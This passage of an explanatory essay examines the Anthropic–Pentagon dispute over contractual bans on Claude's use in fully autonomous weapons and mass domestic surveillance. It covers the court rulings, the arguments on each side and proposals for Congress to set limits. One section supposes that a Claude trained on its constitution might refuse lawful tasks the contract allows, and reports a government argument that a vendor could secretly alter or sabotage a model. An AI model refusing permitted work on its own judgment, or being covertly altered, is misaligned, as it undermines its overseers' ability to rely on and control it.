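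On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

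## The case for limits set by vendors, and the replies

Both courts ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a vendor that limits lawful military use, but did not decide whether vendors should set such limits. Amodei made the main public case for these limits on February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and calls the choice of contractors its "prerogative." Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, opens by conceding that the department may pick its suppliers and negotiate its terms. On the government's side, Joel Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026)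 that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a vendor that sells the military a product it relies on and still "reserves control over lawful military uses."

The D.C. Circuit listed 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, Thayer's, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians, so the dispute does not simply divide soldiers from Silicon Valley. But these supporters backed Anthropic in a case about the supply-chain-risk designation, and someone can oppose that penalty while thinking the Pentagon is right to insist on its terms.

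### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Amodei objects to using today's leading AI models in fully autonomous weapons because he considers them too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. He adds that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot match the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He still calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and says fully autonomous ones "may prove critical."

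This argument assumes that the maker knows where its product fails. In a January email to the department, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei said Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." He also offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. By his account, the department did not accept.

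Supporters of Hegseth's position reply that the military tests its own weapons and is responsible for what they do. It also knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as which sensors feed the model and what a human operator would do in the same situation. Testers already evaluate new Claude models without supervision from Anthropic, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the results with human responses. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology is part of the secretary's job.

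Testing can miss rare errors, however. Suppose the Air Force puts the launcher-hunting drone through 300 trials and it never mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. A model that makes this mistake 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300, so the trials can't confidently rule out an error rate just under 1 percent. Ruling out one error in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 error-free trials. Those trials would also have to resemble a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to fool the model.

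The same arithmetic limits what Anthropic can know, so neither side can be very sure about rare failures. Amodei gave no error rates in his statement, and Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so it learns little from that use.

Even if Anthropic does know more, that knowledge supports a warning better than a ban. An engine maker can tell the Air Force at what temperature an engine is likely to fail, and a pilot in trouble may decide to exceed it anyway. Anthropic needs a further reason to justify a ban. Amodei gives one when he says the company will not knowingly supply a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk, which is a claim about Anthropic's responsibility for what it sells. This claim has some force, particularly for civilians, who have no say in how much risk the department accepts.

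A ban based on unreliability should also end once models improve. Anthropic's usage policy is consistent with this, since it describes the forbidden uses as ones for which Claude "is not ready." But Anthropic would decide when Claude is ready, which is what Hegseth objects to. A contract could avoid this problem by lifting the ban once the model passes a test that both sides accepted in advance.

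### Purchased data and mass surveillance

Amodei's main objection to mass surveillance of Americans is that AI can turn records that reveal little individually into a full picture of a person's life, "automatically and at massive scale." He says the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. His objection doesn't depend on Claude making mistakes, and a more capable model would make the problem worse.

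Suppose an agency wants to identify everyone who attended a protest, and it buys a month of phone location records from a data broker. The records identify each phone only by a code. An analyst picks out the 4,000 phones that were at the protest and checks where each one is at night and during working hours, which gives a likely home and workplace. The analyst then finds a name in address records. Purchased browsing records might also reveal the person's religion or an illness.

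If this takes half an hour per phone, the whole protest takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one analyst's work. Profiling 10 million people this way would take 2,500 analysts a full year. The amount of labor required protected most people, whatever the law allowed. An agency that can run thousands of copies of a model at once no longer needs that labor. Anthropic told the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address."

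Amodei does not claim that every such search is legal. But if this search were legal, a vendor that had signed the "any lawful use" clause would have no contractual ground to object. The search would presumably breach a contract that included Anthropic's ban. Tracing the contacts of one suspected foreign spy probably would not, because Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The cases in between are harder, since an officer can't tell from the word "mass" whether profiling 50 people is too many.

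Anthropic also had a more technical concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." An AI agent told to map the spy's contacts, for example, might go on to profile Americans who merely belong to the same gym.

Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supported Anthropic early in the D.C. case in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

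The usual reply is that elected lawmakers should close any gap in the law. This follows from Hegseth's argument about accountable command, because voters can remove a senator but not Amodei. A company allowed to block legal surveillance it considers excessive could also block surveillance that most voters want.

Amodei's own example can also be used against him. He notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns about purchased data and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. Lawmakers clearly know about it, so a defender of Hegseth could treat their failure to ban it as a decision to allow it. That is a fair reading of the purchases themselves, but it is much less convincing for the profiles of the whole population that AI could build from them, because Congress can tolerate the purchase of some records without approving such profiles.

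A company's ban is a poor substitute for a law. It covers only that company's models, so the agency could run the protest search on a competitor's. Anthropic could also drop the ban at any time. The ban's main advantage is that Anthropic could impose it without waiting for Congress.

### A seller's terms and the charge of a veto

Anthropic can also argue more simply that a seller may offer a product for some uses and not others, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. According to Amodei, the two forbidden uses had never been part of the company's contracts with the department, so the department knew about the limits when it bought the product.

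Thayer replies that the situation changes once the military depends on the product. Any control the vendor has reserved then creates "operational uncertainty," because commanders can't be sure what they may do with a tool they already use. Economists call a related danger the hold-up problem, in which one party waits until the other depends on it and then demands better terms. But here the department, not the vendor, asked for new terms, after about two years under the old ones. That weakens Thayer's complaint but doesn't remove it, because old terms can become more restrictive as the military finds new uses for a general-purpose model.

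How much of a veto Anthropic had depends on what it could do about a violation. Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. If it learned that an officer had used Claude for a forbidden autonomous strike, it could complain of a breach or refuse to supply the next model, but neither would undo the strike.

In practice, the restriction would mostly take effect before any strike. The department's lawyers would tell the officer that the contract forbids it, and the officer would look for another way. This is a real constraint on the military, but calling it a veto is an exaggeration, since it depends on the government keeping its agreements.

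Amodei also promised that Claude would remain available on the terms he had proposed for as long as the department needed it. If the department believes that promise, it would address the fear of a sudden cutoff, but it wouldn't help a commander who wants one of the two forbidden uses.

The D.C. Circuit majority looked beyond the contract and found better support for the idea of a veto. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution," a set of principles that, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom." A model trained this way might refuse to help with the protest search even if the contract allowed it. Lin's finding that the limits are purely contractual applies to the usage policy, so it doesn't rule out such a refusal. But Claude Gov refuses less than the commercial model, and the department can check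 for refusals when it tests each new version.

An "any lawful use" contract won't prevent a refusal that comes from training. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties just by accepting the department's terms. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a vendor's willingness to sign shows some good faith, though a vendor planning sabotage would also sign.

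### Penalties and the debate about AI safety

The fourth argument concerns the rest of the industry. People who build AI systems know a great deal about the dangers, but may stop discussing them if doing so loses their employers business. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation." Trade associations representing government contractors told the same court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen," and said their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process." Trade associations also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). CCIA warned in October that the appeals ruling had left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

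The reply is that declining a supplier is not censorship. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Katsas's reasoning. He accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It excluded the company only after he refused the contract term.

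Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the department could tolerate general talk about AI safety. It explains much less about February, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the department's position in the same public statement. The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk in a company that refused quietly, but she did not believe it. Michael's complaint about Anthropic's hostility in the press supports her view. No other company is known to have refused outright, so there is no real case to settle the point.

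Even if Katsas is right, companies are free to warn the public about autonomous weapons but can lose the military's business if they write the same warning into a contract. That could discourage them from acting on what they say.

There is little direct evidence that people have gone quiet. The briefs mostly contain predictions of silence, and the people who wrote them have an interest in the outcome. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, which shows commercial fear but not self-censorship. Employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, were willing to support it in court in their personal capacities. However, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked at a hearing in California whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. A company deciding what to say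 in public could reasonably take that as a warning.

The reply also doesn't cover Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which the government conceded no statute authorized.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

A third position is that Congress should set the limits, rather than Hegseth or a vendor. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, took this view in October 2026. Its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces.

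Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had already added a provision to the bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). As of mid-October, the Senate's rules were not yet law. The full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

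A statute restricting military use of AI would be consistent with Hegseth's position. His clause permits any *lawful* use, so a new legal ban would narrow what every vendor has agreed to without anyone renegotiating a contract. The ban would apply whichever company's model the military used, and the department's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. Anthropic would get much broader protections than its own contract could provide, and Hegseth could not say that unelected executives had written them.

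The effect of a law on lethal force would depend largely on its wording. A commander who chooses the area, sets the criteria and launches the drone could be said to keep authority over lethal force, even though nobody approves the shot. A law that required only this kind of authority would add little to Directive 3000.09 and would still allow what Anthropic's ban forbids. It also wouldn't cover purchased data, so Congress would have to separately restrict either the purchases or the use of AI to combine the data.

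Another difficulty is that Congress passes only one defense authorization act a year, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests or human approvals instead of writing rules for particular models. But the two sides would still disagree about what the military may do before Congress acts. Hegseth's rule allows any use that Congress has not yet forbidden, while Amodei wants vendors to be able to withhold the most dangerous uses until Congress has acted.

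Congress would also need to find out whether the military was obeying. It can demand reports on classified systems that a vendor never sees, but their usefulness depends on what the department puts in them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic under section 3252, the law required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices that did not discuss any milder measures.
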